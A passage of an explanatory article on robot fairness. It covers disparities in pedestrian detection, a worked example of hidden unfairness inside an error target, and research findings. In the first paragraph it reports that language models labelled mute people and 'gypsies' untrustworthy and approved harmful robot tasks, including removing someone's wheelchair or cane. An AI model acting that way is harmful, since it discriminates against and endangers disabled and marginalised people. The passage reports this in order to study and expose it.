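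Hundt and other colleagues, including Masoumeh Mansouri, who also worked on the Dagstuhl roadmap, later asked language models how a robot should treat people with various personal characteristics. Some answers labeled mute people and "gypsies" untrustworthy. When the researchers described harmful tasks, every model approved at least one that could seriously hurt someone, and several approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The models have since been replaced, and they answered in text without controlling a robot. But newer models that answer well in text have behaved much worse when controlling a simulated robot, so better answers alone wouldn't show that the problem is gone.

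The philosopher Helen Beebee told the Dagstuhl seminar that it isn't clear fairness matters more than other moral concepts in robotics. Treating people fairly means treating them equally unless there is a good reason not to, and a robot can behave badly in many other ways. She seems right about the wheelchair, since taking it would be wrong even if the robot stole from everyone equally. But a robot that watches mute people more closely than others is unfair in her sense.

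Unfairness can also hide inside a good safety record. Suppose a delivery robot fails to notice 0.1 percent of the people it meets, which is the most its maker allows. If 1 percent of those people use wheelchairs and it misses 5 percent of them, it misses only about 0.05 percent of everyone else:

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

The robot meets its target, but it is 100 times as likely to fail to detect a wheelchair user as anyone else, so wheelchair users account for half of its failures despite being 1 percent of the public. Real systems have shown similar but smaller gaps. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight research programs for detecting pedestrians and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults.

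People whom robots detect less reliably may not be able to report the problem. A mother whose son has a near miss with a robot can't tell whether it detects children less reliably than adults or just made a one-off mistake. Only someone with the test results can find out, so experts have to look for such problems before anyone reports them. Regulators could require makers to publish error rates separately for children, wheelchair users and other groups.

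Somebody still has to think of the right groups. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a center for inclusive design in Toronto, tested simulations of automated vehicles using the example of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The vehicles ran the friend over. After the developers trained them on more pictures of people in wheelchairs, they ran her over with greater confidence, because most people in wheelchairs face the way they travel.
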